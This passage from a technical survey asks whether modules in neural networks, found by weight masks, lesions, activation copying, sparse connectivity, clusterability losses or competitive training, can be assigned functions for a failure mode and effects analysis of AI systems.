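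To test reuse, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. One adder would have been enough for both pairs, but the networks learned two. After the researchers removed the weights for the first pair, the feedforward network's accuracy fell to 20% on that pair but only to 94% on the second. In the LSTM, the figures were 2% and 100%. The masks could detect a shared adder, since they showed almost complete sharing when the researchers copied one pair's input and output weights over the other's so that the hidden layers received identical signals.

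They compared the two experiments and concluded that sharing depends more on where inputs and outputs are located than on how similar the operations are. A function such as "add two numbers" may therefore need several rows in the failure analysis table, and repairing one adder would leave the other unchanged.

The same pattern appeared in harder tasks. SCAN is a data set of commands such as "jump twice", which a network has to translate into "JUMP JUMP". Csordás and colleagues trained networks on all kinds of commands, then trained masks on examples that included "jump" but left out its combinations with other words. The masked networks did much worse on the missing combinations, although the remaining examples covered all the rules. The networks had evidently used some weights for particular combinations rather than general rules. These networks may therefore not have a part that an analyst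 could describe as "handles 'twice'" in the function column.

The results for image classes are more encouraging. Csordás and colleagues trained masks on CIFAR-10 with one class left out, and accuracy on that class dropped by roughly 40 to 60% in a small convolutional network and by almost 100% in a deeper one, with little effect on other classes. Without the weights specific to "airplane", the small network tended to label airplanes as birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds. This pattern of errors is close to a usable entry in the effect column. The results also suggest that a network can have class-specific weights even if its clusters are not class-specific, although no one has compared the two methods on the same network. However, some of the drop may come from the masking itself, because training a mask without airplanes does not reward preserving the ability to answer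 "airplane".

#### Spare copies

Masks found in the same network are quite repeatable. Two masks trained separately for the same pair of CIFAR-10 classes shared 93% of the weights that either used. But a repeatable mask can still miss spare copies of a function. In a variant of the double-addition experiment, Csordás and colleagues removed only the hidden-layer weights that one pair's mask had selected, leaving the input and output layers complete. Both additions still worked about 90% of the time. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the hidden layers contain several subnetworks that can each perform the same function.

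Weights may therefore have been in use even if removing them causes no loss. A large loss doesn't prove that the removed weights performed the function, because they might only have carried signals to the part that does, just as cutting a car's battery cable stops the radio.

### Sub-tasks and combinations

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) looked for the steps within a single task, which Csordás and colleagues did not do. They used puzzles in which a network has to pick the odd one out of four images. In three of the images, one shape is inside another and touching it, and the fourth breaks one of these conditions. They trained one mask for "inside" and another for "touching", then checked whether the network could still judge one condition after they removed the weights for the other.

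Masking weights often isolated a subnetwork for a single sub-task, both in image networks and in a small language model that judged grammatical agreement. In networks that had to judge both whether shapes touched and how many there were, a small subnetwork seemed to handle touching, while the handling of number was more diffuse. Three of the results, though, were not significantly different from those of networks with random weights. Training a mask is a form of learning, so it can produce a function that the network didn't have. An analyst would therefore need to compare the results with those from random networks before entering a masked group in a worksheet. The method also finds only sub-tasks that someone has thought to look for, so it can't provide the full coverage that an FMEA is supposed to have.

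Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained masks for ten operations on strings, such as reversing a string or writing it twice, in a transformer with 58 million parameters. Their masks switch off activations, the outputs of individual neurons, instead of weights. Most pairs of masks shared 20 to 30% of the activations that either one used. Combining the masks for "repeat" and "reverse" produced a subnetwork that could perform a third operation, echoing the last symbol, with 78% accuracy. Neither mask could do this alone. Listing what each group does by itself would miss behaviour that appears only when both are active.

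The groups researchers find also depend on how they switch off the rest of the network. Mondorf and colleagues mainly replaced each inactive neuron's output with its average value. When they used zero instead, they found noticeably different sets of neurons, even where the masked network still closely matched the original. Two analysts could therefore draw different boundaries in the same network without either making a mistake.

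Researchers can sometimes reuse parts of a network in calculations where the network itself does not reuse them. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained small networks on five calculations, including a + b, ab and a(a + b), with a penalty that favours few connections. They silenced one weight at a time to measure its effect on each calculation. For each calculation, they kept the quarter of each matrix's weights that affected the output most, excluding any with no effect. They then fed the output of the addition weights into the multiplication weights to compute a(a + b), without further training. In the more strongly penalized networks, this chain did at least as well as the full network.

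This is the closest any of these experiments comes to connecting parts like ordinary components. It worked partly because the researchers converted the intermediate result back into the network's normal input format, so the parts connected through an interface they had designed. Shi and colleagues also warn that silencing single weights can miss redundant pathways. If two weights do the same job, removing either one may change little, and both will look unimportant.

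### Lesions in language models

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) made 2,528 lesions in five models with about a billion parameters each. Each lesion zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one matrix of one layer. They then gave each damaged model a text version of a clinical test for aphasia, the loss of language after brain injury, and had another language model check the answers for 21 symptoms.

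Lesions in feed-forward networks shifted the symptoms towards unclear meaning and drifting off topic, while attention lesions shifted them towards problems with fluency and word forms. The difference was consistent but small. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of answers after feed-forward lesions and 56.8% after attention lesions, and the largest shift the paper lists towards any one feed-forward symptom was 2.2 percentage points. These profiles are too similar for an analyst to identify which part has failed.

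In a model with seven billion parameters, destroying a component in a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. Damage appeared only when the researchers lesioned several layers together. A worksheet that considers one failure at a time would therefore have "none" in every effect cell. Testing combinations quickly becomes laborious, since a model with 30 layers and seven matrices per layer has 21,945 pairs of matrices. In the seven-billion-parameter model, even lesioning the pairs that the researchers tried had little effect.

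A lesion also puts a network into internal states that it never encountered during training, so later layers may respond in ways unrelated to the missing part's usual function. Roll and colleagues got similar results when they replaced weights with their average instead of zero, but they still describe a lesion as a "controlled stress test" and not as a measure of a component's normal function. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) also raises the possibility that, in mixture-of-experts models, a lesion looks local partly because of how the router distributes tokens.

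Researchers can cause more specific damage by searching for the components that produce it. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that ranks attention heads by how far removing each one makes the model's speech resemble a chosen type of aphasia. It removes heads in that order until a classifier recognizes the type, then restores any whose removal wasn't needed. The search succeeded in 38 of 42 trials, whereas learned masks in the style of Csordás and colleagues succeeded in 4 to 10. The comparison favours the search, because the same classifier guided it and judged the results, but human experts agreed with the classifier's label for 90% of the damaged answers.

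Even so, the sets of heads for different types of aphasia overlapped heavily, and the effects carried over poorly to other tasks. The search also reverses the order of an FMEA, since it starts with a failure and assembles a set of heads that can cause it. This is useful for the cause column, but it doesn't show that the heads' normal function is to produce grammatical sentences.

### Copying activations instead of deleting them

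Some of these problems are less severe if researchers insert activity from a working model instead of removing activity. In *Specialist Mediators*, Asiaee (2026) compares a language model before and after further training on a subject. He gives both versions the same input and copies the activations of selected components from the further-trained version into the original. If the original then does better, some of the improvement from the further training flows through those components. In a model with 410 million parameters, copying the activations of five components recovered over 90% of the improvement on general-knowledge and biomedical questions, measured by the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

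Other sets of components might work as well as these five. Scores for single components can also be misleading. If one component affects the output only through a second, copying either can recover the same improvement, and adding their scores counts it twice. Asiaee therefore uses single scores to rank candidates and then tests whole sets. The copied values are less artificial than zeros because they come from a real model processing the same input, but the result is still a hybrid that neither version would produce alone.

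Asiaee also trained small add-on modules at different places in the model, keeping the number of adjustable weights equal. The modules' performance did not depend only on whether they were placed at the components that carried the improvement. An analyst who had traced a fault to five components would still have to find out whether retraining them could repair it.

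## Networks trained on tasks with known parts

When removing a group of neurons causes no clear loss, researchers can't tell whether the group has no distinct function or they tested for the wrong one. They can avoid this problem by designing a task that consists of two separate jobs and checking whether the network's modules divide the work the same way. These conditions are favourable for matching modules to functions, so a mismatch suggests that modules may also fail to match functions in networks whose sub-tasks are unknown.

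### Two digits and one shared bit

In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) built networks from two sub-networks of 100 neurons each. Each sub-network is densely connected internally, receives its own handwritten digit, and exchanges signals with the other through a limited number of connections. The network has to output one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit otherwise. For example, if the left digit is correct when both are odd or both are even, the answer for 3 and 7 is 3, and the answer for 3 and 8 is 8.

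An engineer would have each sub-network recognize its own digit and tell the other only whether that digit is odd or even, which takes a single bit. Béna and Goodman tested how sparse the cross-connections had to be before training produced this division of labour. They varied p, the fraction of possible cross-connections that are present. With 100 neurons on each side, there are 10,000 possible connections in each direction. The structural modularity of the network is

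Q = ½ × (1 − p) / (1 + p)

Q is the share of connections inside modules minus the share expected by chance, the same kind of modularity score that Wang computed for GPT-2's attention heads. The sub-networks have 20,000 internal connections and 20,000p cross-connections, so the internal share is 1/(1 + p). The share expected by chance is ½, so Q = 1/(1 + p) − ½. With two equal modules, Q can't exceed 0.5.

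| Connections each way | p | Q | Share of connections that cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1,765 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 15% |
| 1,100 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.4999 | 0.01% |

There is no agreed measure of specialization, so Béna and Goodman use three. For the bottleneck measure, they pass each sub-network's output through a layer of five neurons, freeze the trained network, and retrain the final connections to name one of the digits. Without this narrow layer, retraining could recover the digit even from a sub-network with random internal weights. For the mask measure, they train a mask that keeps the 5% of weights most useful for naming a digit, and count how many of those weights are in each sub-network. For the correlation measure, they compare a sub-network's activity across pairs of inputs that share one digit. If the sub-network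 specializes in the left digit, changing only the right one should hardly affect its activity.

They convert each result into a score, (own − other) / (own + other), where 1 is complete specialization and 0 is none. If the left sub-network contains 90% of the weights selected for the left digit and 30% of those selected for the right, its score is (0.9 − 0.3) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5.

The bottleneck and correlation scores start to rise only when Q exceeds 0.49, which means fewer than 100 connections each way. The mask score starts to rise earlier, but only slightly until Q is around 0.4. At Q = 0.35, the sub-networks show little or no specialization on any measure.

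A boundary with a Q of 0.35 would look good in most networks. Only 15% of the connections cross it. In the most clusterable of Filan and colleagues' ordinary image MLPs, about 70% of an average cluster's connection weight went outside the cluster. The comparison is rough because the first figure counts connections and the second adds up their weights. An analyst who found such a boundary might well write "recognizes the left digit" in the function column, and would be wrong. Visible structure therefore doesn't establish what a part does, even when it exactly matches the task's separable sub-tasks.

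The thresholds may not apply to other tasks. Béna and Goodman suggest that specialization may need such sparse connections because the sub-networks have only one bit to exchange. A hundred connections can carry far more, including the identity of the whole digit. Sub-tasks that need to share more information might separate at a different value of Q, or not at all.

### Resources, inputs and timing

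Later experiments in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) used modules of 25 neurons, which were large enough for the task but had little spare capacity. Béna and Goodman also added a lesion measure. They trained one readout to identify both digits from the two modules' activity, then silenced one module to see which digit the readout could no longer identify. Specialization was still weak at Q values above 0.4.

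The modules specialized more when they had fewer neurons or fewer cross-connections. When both modules saw both digits, they divided the work mainly if each was too small to recognize both. If the two digits were often the same, the modules didn't specialize, because knowing one digit revealed a lot about the other. They specialized more when they had to recognize letters from two separate sets.

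The way the network produced its answer also affected the division of labour. In one design, each module produced an answer and the network used the more confident one. The same module often ended up producing every final answer, so it needed information about both digits. Béna and Goodman note that producing the answer and supplying information to the other module are arguably specialized roles too, although their measures don't detect them. An analyst who tested only for digit recognition could therefore wrongly conclude that neither module had a distinct function.

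A module's role could also change while the network processed a single input. With many cross-connections, specialization dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate. With noisy images, specialization kept falling as the modules exchanged more information. When only one digit had appeared, both modules began to specialize in it. Once the second digit appeared, each initially specialized in its own digit.

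An analyst would have to list these changes as operating modes. For this network, the modes might include "before the modules communicate" and "only the left digit is visible". The modes of a language model are harder to identify.

### Separable tasks in ordinary networks

Filan and colleagues trained networks without built-in modules on tasks with separable parts, and measured whether the weights formed clusters. For their "halves" data sets, they squeezed two images side by side into one. In the "diff" version, the images come from random classes and the answer is the last digit of the sum of the class numbers, so 7 and 8 give 5. The network could process each half separately before combining the results. In the "same" version, both images come from the same class and the answer is that class, so either half is enough.

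A convolutional network would apply the same filters to both halves, so Filan and colleagues made "stack" data sets for these networks, which put the two images in separate input channels, like two colours in one picture.

The table shows the average n-cut of the trained networks, then the average for their shuffled copies. A lower n-cut means more separate clusters. The brackets show how many of five networks had a lower n-cut than all their shuffled copies.

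| Data set | Same | Diff |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST halves | 10.04 vs 10.10 (2) | 9.87 vs 10.31 (5) |
| MNIST halves, pruned | 8.92 vs 9.04 (3) | 8.46 vs 9.18 (5) |
| Fashion halves | 9.78 vs 9.92 (4) | 9.88 vs 10.25 (5) |
| Fashion halves, pruned | 8.45 vs 8.80 (4) | 8.64 vs 9.05 (5) |
| MNIST stack | 10.70 vs 10.68 (0) | 10.55 vs 10.58 (1) |
| MNIST stack, pruned | 10.35 vs 9.97 (0) | 10.23 vs 10.02 (0) |
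| Fashion stack | 10.70 vs 10.70 (0) | 10.52 vs 10.57 (3) |
| Fashion stack, pruned | 10.33 vs 10.11 (0) | 9.95 vs 9.99 (0) |

All 20 "halves-diff" networks beat their shuffles, compared with 13 of the 20 "halves-same" networks. The separable task therefore affected how training arranged the weights. But it lowered the n-cut itself only for digits, and raised it slightly for clothing. In the "stack" experiments, the separable task gave a lower n-cut every time, though only 4 of those 20 networks beat all their shuffles. Even at the lowest n-cut in the table, 8.45, about 70% of a cluster's connection weight leaves it. The n-cut also doesn't show whether any cluster corresponds to one of the two images.

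The clearest effect appeared in networks that Filan and colleagues trained to compute 512 polynomials, all built from the same nine terms, such as x²y. After pruning, these networks had an average n-cut of 8.01, compared with 9.30 for their shuffled versions.

Filan and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of two unrelated tasks, one using handwritten digits and the other using pictures of vertical lines, which the network had to count. The n-cut was 7.96, between 7.36 for lines alone and 8.88 for digits alone. It should have been lower than both if separate regions had handled the two kinds of picture. Filan and colleagues caution that the line pictures are artificial, so the result may not generalize.

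Networks can mix sub-tasks that don't need to communicate. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained networks with four inputs and four outputs, where each output depended only on its own input. Four separate channels would have been enough, but ordinary training produced networks that mixed the inputs and separated them again in later layers. For example, one layer can hold a + b and a − b, and the next can recover a by averaging the two. Mixed solutions far outnumber separate ones, and the training error doesn't favour the separate ones. Four clusters appeared only when Qian and colleagues added noise that grew with each neuron's activity, or an equivalent penalty. This makes it less likely that Béna and Goodman's sub-networks failed to specialize just because their task required communication.

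### Functions without a group of neurons

Functions can be separable even when individual neurons mix them. If one neuron's activity is a + b and another's is a − b, silencing either neuron damages both a and b. But the two activities sum to 2a, so removing that combination removes a and leaves b intact.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for such combinations in recurrent networks trained on 11 tasks from neuroscience. They compared two tasks that require different computations. In one, the network responds in the direction opposite a stimulus, and in the other, it reports which of two stimuli is stronger. They wanted to find a double dissociation, in which one removal impairs only the first task and another impairs only the second.

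In networks whose neurons used tanh, removing groups of neurons scored 0.00 on an index of double dissociation. Removing combinations of activity scored 0.37 when the combinations had to be at right angles, and 0.47 when they didn't. In networks that used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, removing groups of neurons scored 0.59. The choice of activation function can therefore determine whether a group of neurons is a suitable item for an FMEA worksheet.

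An analyst could put a combination of neuron activities in the item column instead of a group of neurons. However, Saha and colleagues found their combinations by training a program on the two tasks, so the analyst would have to know the functions first. This approach also would not justify the boundary between Béna and Goodman's sub-networks, because the bottleneck measure used to test that boundary did not require individual neurons to specialize.

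### Built-in modules and known domains

Even when a network has built-in modules, they may not divide the work sensibly. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, trained about 20,000 models on artificial data in which each example follows one of 2 to 32 known rules. In the simplest version, a rule is a particular weighted sum of two inputs. They gave each modular network as many modules as there were rules, so each rule could have its own module.

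Networks usually performed best when Mittal and colleagues assigned each rule to its own module. When training had to find the assignment, some modules handled several rules while others were barely used, and this became worse with more rules. The problem persisted even when the choice of module could depend only on a label identifying the rule. An analyst therefore can't assume that a network with as many modules as functions has one module for each function.

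In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with real text. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts, including German, Thai and Arabic. The model has 32 experts and uses four for each token, so each language could have its own four. They also built a reference router that reserves four experts for each language.

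Digits and punctuation appear in every language, so a separate classifier picked out the half of the tokens whose language was easiest to identify. The reference router sent these to their language's experts and let the model learn where to send the rest. This gave a lower prediction error than any of the fully learned routers tested. Forcing every token to its language's experts gave a higher error than the learned routers, so dividing by language suited only some of the tokens.

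Falke and colleagues score a learned router by its routing purity. For each expert, they find the largest share of its identifiable tokens that comes from one language, then average these shares over the experts. An expert has a purity of 0.7 if 70% of its identifiable tokens are Thai, and 0.125 if they come equally from all eight languages.

Purity depended heavily on how many sequences of text the load balancing covered, and much less on the balancing method. Each training sequence contained 8,192 tokens in a single language, so balancing within one sequence pushes the router to spread Thai text across all 32 experts. Balancing across up to 64 sequences lets some experts specialize in Thai while others handle different languages. Two models with identical architecture diagrams could therefore need different entries in the function column because of this one training setting.

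Specialization also varied with depth. In an eight-layer version of the model, purity was low in the first expert layer under every setting and high in the last. Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern in their small networks trained on five calculations. They scored how far each layer's important weights served a single calculation, with higher scores meaning more specialization. With a fairly strong penalty on connections, the median score reached 0.88 in the deepest hidden layer, while the first layer remained weakly specialized. An analyst might therefore be able to write usable rows for late layers but not for early ones.

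Even perfect purity would leave the function column incomplete, because purity measures which tokens an expert receives, not what the expert does with them. All four Thai experts would get the same entry. The reference router provides part of a designed function, because Falke and colleagues decide before training which experts will handle which language. To define failure, an analyst would still need to add a performance limit, such as a maximum prediction error on Thai text.

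### Toy tasks and large models

Networks with a few dozen neurons, trained on a puzzle about digits, may reveal little about large language models. Béna and Goodman accept that their set-up may be too simple for specialization to emerge, but they also argue that if a fixed description of each module's function fails in such a simple network, it is unlikely to work in a more complicated one.

The objection is stronger against their numbers than against their main conclusion. A single counterexample is enough to show that structure doesn't guarantee function, but not how often they fail to match in large models. There is also no reason to expect the threshold for a transformer to be 0.49.

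Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, trained networks on more realistic data, photographs from 100 classes. The most active module was a much weaker indicator of a photograph's class when training had encouraged clustered weights than when it had made the modules compete for images. Structural separation was therefore a poor way to produce specialized modules here too, although these networks were still far smaller than today's language models.

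Tests on larger models have been less direct. Falke and colleagues trained a model with 9.6 billion parameters and found that balancing over more sequences lowered its prediction error. They didn't measure its routing purity, which requires text with known domains. Saha and colleagues separated grammar from meaning in existing language models, but they tested this by checking which sentences produced similar internal activity, not by damaging the models to see which abilities they lost.

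It is also unclear which of the toy networks a large model most resembles. Béna and Goodman's modules specialized when they had little spare capacity. A large language model has billions of parameters but also far more to learn, so it may not have much spare capacity either.

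## Training dense networks to form modules

An ordinary network is dense, meaning all its neurons work on every input, and ordinary training does little to make it form modules. Béna and Goodman found that modules form in small networks under the right pressure, such as scarce connections or noise, as did Qian and colleagues. Other researchers have trained larger dense networks under similar pressure. An FMEA row needs both a boundary and a function, and the methods differ in which of these the engineer fixes before training.

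### Penalizing connections between groups

Filan and colleagues' measure of clusterability, the n-cut, is hard to train on directly because it jumps when a neuron moves from one cluster to another, and training needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the weights. Filan and colleagues therefore added a penalty based on the eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian. The k smallest eigenvalues add up to at most the lowest n-cut for k clusters, so reducing them makes a lower n-cut possible. In the four-neuron example, the two smallest are 0 and 0.33, and the n-cut is also 0.33. After the shuffle that gave neuron A both large weights, they are 0 and 1, and the n-cut is 1.09. MLPs trained with this penalty became more clusterable and lost little accuracy. Filan and colleagues also tried starting training from already clustered weights.

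Brain-Inspired Modular Training, which Liu, Gan and Tegmark introduced in 2023, gives every neuron a position in space and penalizes each connection according to its strength and length. A weight of 2 across a distance of 3 incurs the same penalty as a weight of 6 across a distance of 1, so the penalty is lower when strongly connected neurons are close together. The program also swaps neurons' positions when this shortens the connections. Golechha and colleagues note that the swaps take a lot of computation, so the program makes them only at intervals.

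Nainani (2024) tested the method with automated circuit discovery, in which a program searches for the part of a network, called a circuit, that produces a given behaviour. In networks trained this way, the search was faster and found sparser circuits. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) extended the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards. They penalized long connections in an agent that moves around a small grid, and two modules formed, one for each direction of movement. Changing the weights confirmed these roles. An analyst could enter the roles in the function column, but only as discovered functions. The task itself also had two obvious parts.

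### Training with a clusterability loss

Golechha and colleagues train directly on their score C, the share of a matrix's squared weights that stays inside clusters. The program minimizes

training loss = prediction error − λ × (C₁ + C₂ + …)

with one C for each matrix they want to cluster. They report results for λ = 40 and found similar results at other values. C is a ratio, so shrinking all the weights together doesn't improve it. The network has to weaken the connections between clusters relative to those inside them, and large crossing weights come under the most pressure because C squares them.

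Golechha and colleagues choose the clusters arbitrarily, usually dividing the neurons into four equal blocks by position, because the benefit of a more careful starting division disappeared during training. The engineer sets the boundaries first, and training rearranges the calculation to fit them. The analyst can therefore fill in the item column before training begins, but the boundaries provide no information for the function column.

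The loss separates the blocks very effectively. With four clusters, Pythia-70m's score rose from 0.24 to 0.97 after two passes through the fine-tuning data, and with eight clusters it rose from 0.12 to 0.95. A small transformer learned a modular addition task perfectly with all its components completely clustered.

A score of 0.97 still leaves more interaction between clusters than it seems to. With four equal clusters, three quarters of the positions in a matrix are crossing positions. If crossing and internal weights differ only in scale, a typical crossing weight is about a ninth the size of an internal one, and the crossing weights together would make up about a quarter of the total absolute weight. That is far below the 75% expected by chance, but still too much for an analyst to leave off an interface diagram. In the language models, Golechha and colleagues clustered only the feed-forward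 matrices, so attention can also carry signals between clusters.

#### Switching clusters on and off

Golechha and colleagues tested whether each cluster is sufficient or necessary for a class, much as Csordás and colleagues did with masks. The "on" test runs only one cluster and the unclustered layers, and the "off" test switches off only that cluster.

In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, one cluster was necessary and sufficient for recognizing trucks. Another was almost sufficient for recognizing ships and also contributed to recognizing airplanes and birds, perhaps because all three have pointed fronts. The intact network was over 95% accurate on every class. Networks this small usually do much worse on new photographs, so this accuracy was probably measured on training images, and the clusters' roles might be less clear on new ones.

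The first paper on the method, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (2024), presented the clusters' specialization in particular classes as a benefit of modular training. The July 2025 version of Golechha and colleagues' paper differs, reporting that blocks of neurons also specialized in networks trained without the clusterability loss. The loss separated the clusters but apparently didn't cause them to specialize. An analyst might still prefer the clustered network, because a cluster specialized in trucks is easier to analyze when it has few outside connections than an equally specialized block with many.

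The clustered network had smaller circuits. Golechha and colleagues pruned each network as far as they could while preserving its performance on one class, then counted the remaining weights. The unclustered network needed 61% more weights per class on average, ranging from 33% to 90%. Smaller circuits give an analyst fewer places to look for the cause of a failure. But some of the difference may simply reflect the loss, which had already made most of the weights between clusters small enough to remove.

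#### Clusters in language models

The results for GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, are harder to interpret. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text with four clusters in its feed-forward layers. For each layer, they looked for the highest clusterability they could reach before performance dropped. They then tested each cluster on its own, using examples that the intact model got right. About 30% of examples depended on all four clusters in the model without the clusterability loss, compared with about 1% in the clustered model.

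The paper gives conflicting accounts of what these figures count. One caption says they count the clusters needed for a correct answer, and that one or two are usually enough in the clustered model. An appendix says they count the clusters that fail when used alone, so a score of one means that each of the other three clusters can produce the right answer by itself. The introduction says that clusters in both models usually can't solve an example alone.

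These readings would lead to very different FMEA worksheets. If each example needs only one or two particular clusters, the clusters may be specialists, and losing one should cause a specific failure. If three of the four clusters can each handle an example alone, they are backups for one another, and losing one should have almost no effect. The rest of the model may also predict some tokens without any cluster, and switching off all four would test this.

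Golechha and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma, a model with about a billion parameters, on chemistry questions. The clusters hardly specialized by type of question, with or without the clusterability loss, and the model trained without that loss performed better. They suggest that clusters specialize only when the network's features are already concentrated in particular neurons. If so, an analyst couldn't give a block of neurons a definite function just by separating it from its neighbours.

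### Making modules compete for inputs

Rossigneux and Haroun leave the weights alone and instead control which neurons the network uses for each input. Their method, Sparse Competitive Modules, divides a layer into blocks, usually four, and works as follows:

1. For each photograph, it measures the strength of each block's activity, as the square root of the summed squares.
2. It converts the strengths into probabilities that sum to 1.
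3. It keeps the strongest block and sets the others to zero, both during training and afterwards.

The blocks work much like experts, but without a separate router to choose between them. The training loss is

prediction error + 0.1 × (average entropy per photograph − entropy of average use)

Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. The first entropy term favours a clear choice of block for each photograph. The second favours using all the blocks equally over a batch, since otherwise one block might process every photograph.

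For example, suppose there are two blocks and two photographs. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 for the first photograph and 0.1 and 0.9 for the second, the entropy is 0.33 for each photograph and 0.69 for average use, so the bracket equals −0.37. The bracket is 0 if both photographs have the same probabilities, whether those are higher for one block or equal for both. The loss is therefore lowest when different photographs use different blocks. It doesn't use the class labels, which affect training only through the prediction error.

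ImageNet-100 is a set of photographs from 100 classes. On this dataset, classes in the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance. When Rossigneux and Haroun trained separate networks with 4, 8 and 16 modules, the smaller modules tended to cover subgroups of the classes covered by the larger ones.

#### Does clustering harm accuracy and specialization?

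Rossigneux and Haroun argue that enforcing clusterability reduces accuracy and fails to give modules meaningful roles. Their "clustered baseline" is a network trained with the method Golechha and colleagues proposed. The table compares it with an ordinary network and with their own. Mutual information measures how much knowing which module is most active reveals about the class. With four modules, it can be at most ln 4, or 1.39. The last rows show results after removing one module at a time, and a module's "own classes" are those for which it is usually the most active.

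| | Ordinary | Clustered | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ImageNet-100 | 58.8% | 57.7% | 57.8% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | 47.8% | 49.0% | 48.9% |
| Mutual information, ImageNet-100 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Mutual information, CIFAR-100 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| Second layer: points lost, own / other classes | 32.2 / 21.6 | 37.4 / 15.5 | 22.4 / 11.4 |
| Third layer: points lost, own / other classes | 19.9 / 13.1 | 24.5 / 10.6 | 27.3 / 9.2 |

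The accuracy results don't show that clustering harms the network. On ImageNet-100, the clustered and competitive networks were each about one point less accurate than the ordinary one, but on CIFAR-100 both were slightly more accurate. On two other random selections of 100 classes, the clustered and ordinary networks were almost equally accurate.

The evidence on specialization is mixed. Measured by mutual information, the competitive modules are far more specialized than the clustered ones. But removing a clustered module from the second layer reduces performance on its own classes by 22 points more than on the others. For a competitive module, the difference is only 11 points, about the same as for an arbitrary block of an ordinary network. In the third layer, the competitive modules have the largest difference, at 18 points. These removal results come from one training run per method,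 so small differences may not mean much.

The two measures can disagree because the module most active for a class may not be the one that distinguishes that class from others. An analyst needs the removal results for the effect column, whereas activity provides only a candidate for the function column. The competitive modules have one clear practical advantage: each has between 23 and 28 classes of its own, while a single module in the clustered network's third layer has 86 of the 100. A worksheet based on that layer's modules would therefore provide very little information about most classes.

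Even the competitive modules are not solely responsible for their classes. This network was about 59% accurate, and removing a second-layer module lowered accuracy on that module's own classes by 22 points, so many photographs in those classes were still classified correctly.

Modules can also have blurred boundaries. In the version that Rossigneux and Haroun use for most experiments, neurons sit on a ring and can belong partly to several modules, whose widths change during training. This raised mutual information from 0.41 to 0.64 with four modules, but it means that one faulty neuron could appear in more than one row of the analysis.

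#### Modules that work only together or only apart

Rossigneux and Haroun also trained a network with the same competitive loss but kept all the modules active during training. The modules again came to favour different classes, but accuracy fell when only the strongest module was left on, because each had learned to rely on signals from the others.

This is a problem for failure analysis, since engineers like to test a component on its own before installing it. A module from a densely trained network may fail such a test but work well inside the network. The "on" test has the same weakness, because a cluster that does nothing useful alone may still perform a specific function in combination with the others.

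Modules trained to work alone have the opposite problem, because the network loses accuracy when they run together. When Rossigneux and Haroun switched on all the modules of a competitive network at once, accuracy fell from 58.1% to 53.5% with one layer divided into modules, and from 59.4% to 36.2% with two. Unlike a lesion, this test imitates parts that operate when they shouldn't, and the drop is large enough that a worksheet should include this failure mode.

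Dividing the first of the three fully connected layers reduced accuracy from 58.8% to 57.2%, probably because its features are still useful to every class. Dividing the second or third layer caused no such drop. The method also worked in two standard image networks, ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, where it reduced accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Rossigneux and Haroun haven't yet tried it on language models, and they divided no more than three layers of any network.

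### Assigning neurons to classes

With the methods described so far, someone has to work out after training what each module does. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (Ngo, Hassan and colleagues, 2024) presents MODA, a method that chooses the modules' functions in advance. MODA aims to produce one module for each class in an image classifier, and it uses the class labels to shape the activity in every layer.

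The method forms modules by adding three terms to the prediction error. The affinity loss falls when photographs of the same class activate similar neurons, and the dispersion loss falls when photographs of different classes activate different ones. Both use cosine similarity, which compares the pattern of activity and ignores its strength. If a layer's two neurons respond to ships with (3, 1) and to trucks with (1, 3), the similarity is 0.6. Responses of (3, 0) and (0, 3) have a similarity of 0, which is the goal for different classes. The compactness loss reduces total activity, so that photographs of each class activate few neurons.

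After training, the truck module consists of every neuron that is active on at least 90% of the truck photographs in the training set. The engineer therefore chooses the module's function beforehand and lets training determine its boundary, the reverse of Golechha and colleagues' approach. A neuron that meets the threshold for several classes belongs to several modules.

Average accuracy across five data sets and three types of network was 83.7%, compared with 83.9% for ordinary training, but training took about a third longer. In VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, the average module contained 2.7% of the network's weights. Two modules shared an average of 1.4% of the network's weights, or about half of each module. Nearly all of this sharing was in the early layers. Modules had over 99% of their weights in common in the first three layers and less than 0.15% in the last three.

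This suggests a parts list with shared early layers and separate late modules. An analyst would treat a fault in the early layers as a common cause that could affect every class. But on harder images, the modules could recognize their classes only because they included almost the entire network. In ResNet18 trained on either of two 100-class subsets of ImageNet, the average module contained 98% or 99% of the network.

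#### Is "recognizes trucks" a designed function?

The engineer decides before training that certain neurons will recognize trucks, whereas no one designed the role of Golechha and colleagues' truck cluster. If the assigned neurons stay inactive on a photograph of a truck, the analyst can call this a failure without first asking whether the neurons were mislabeled.

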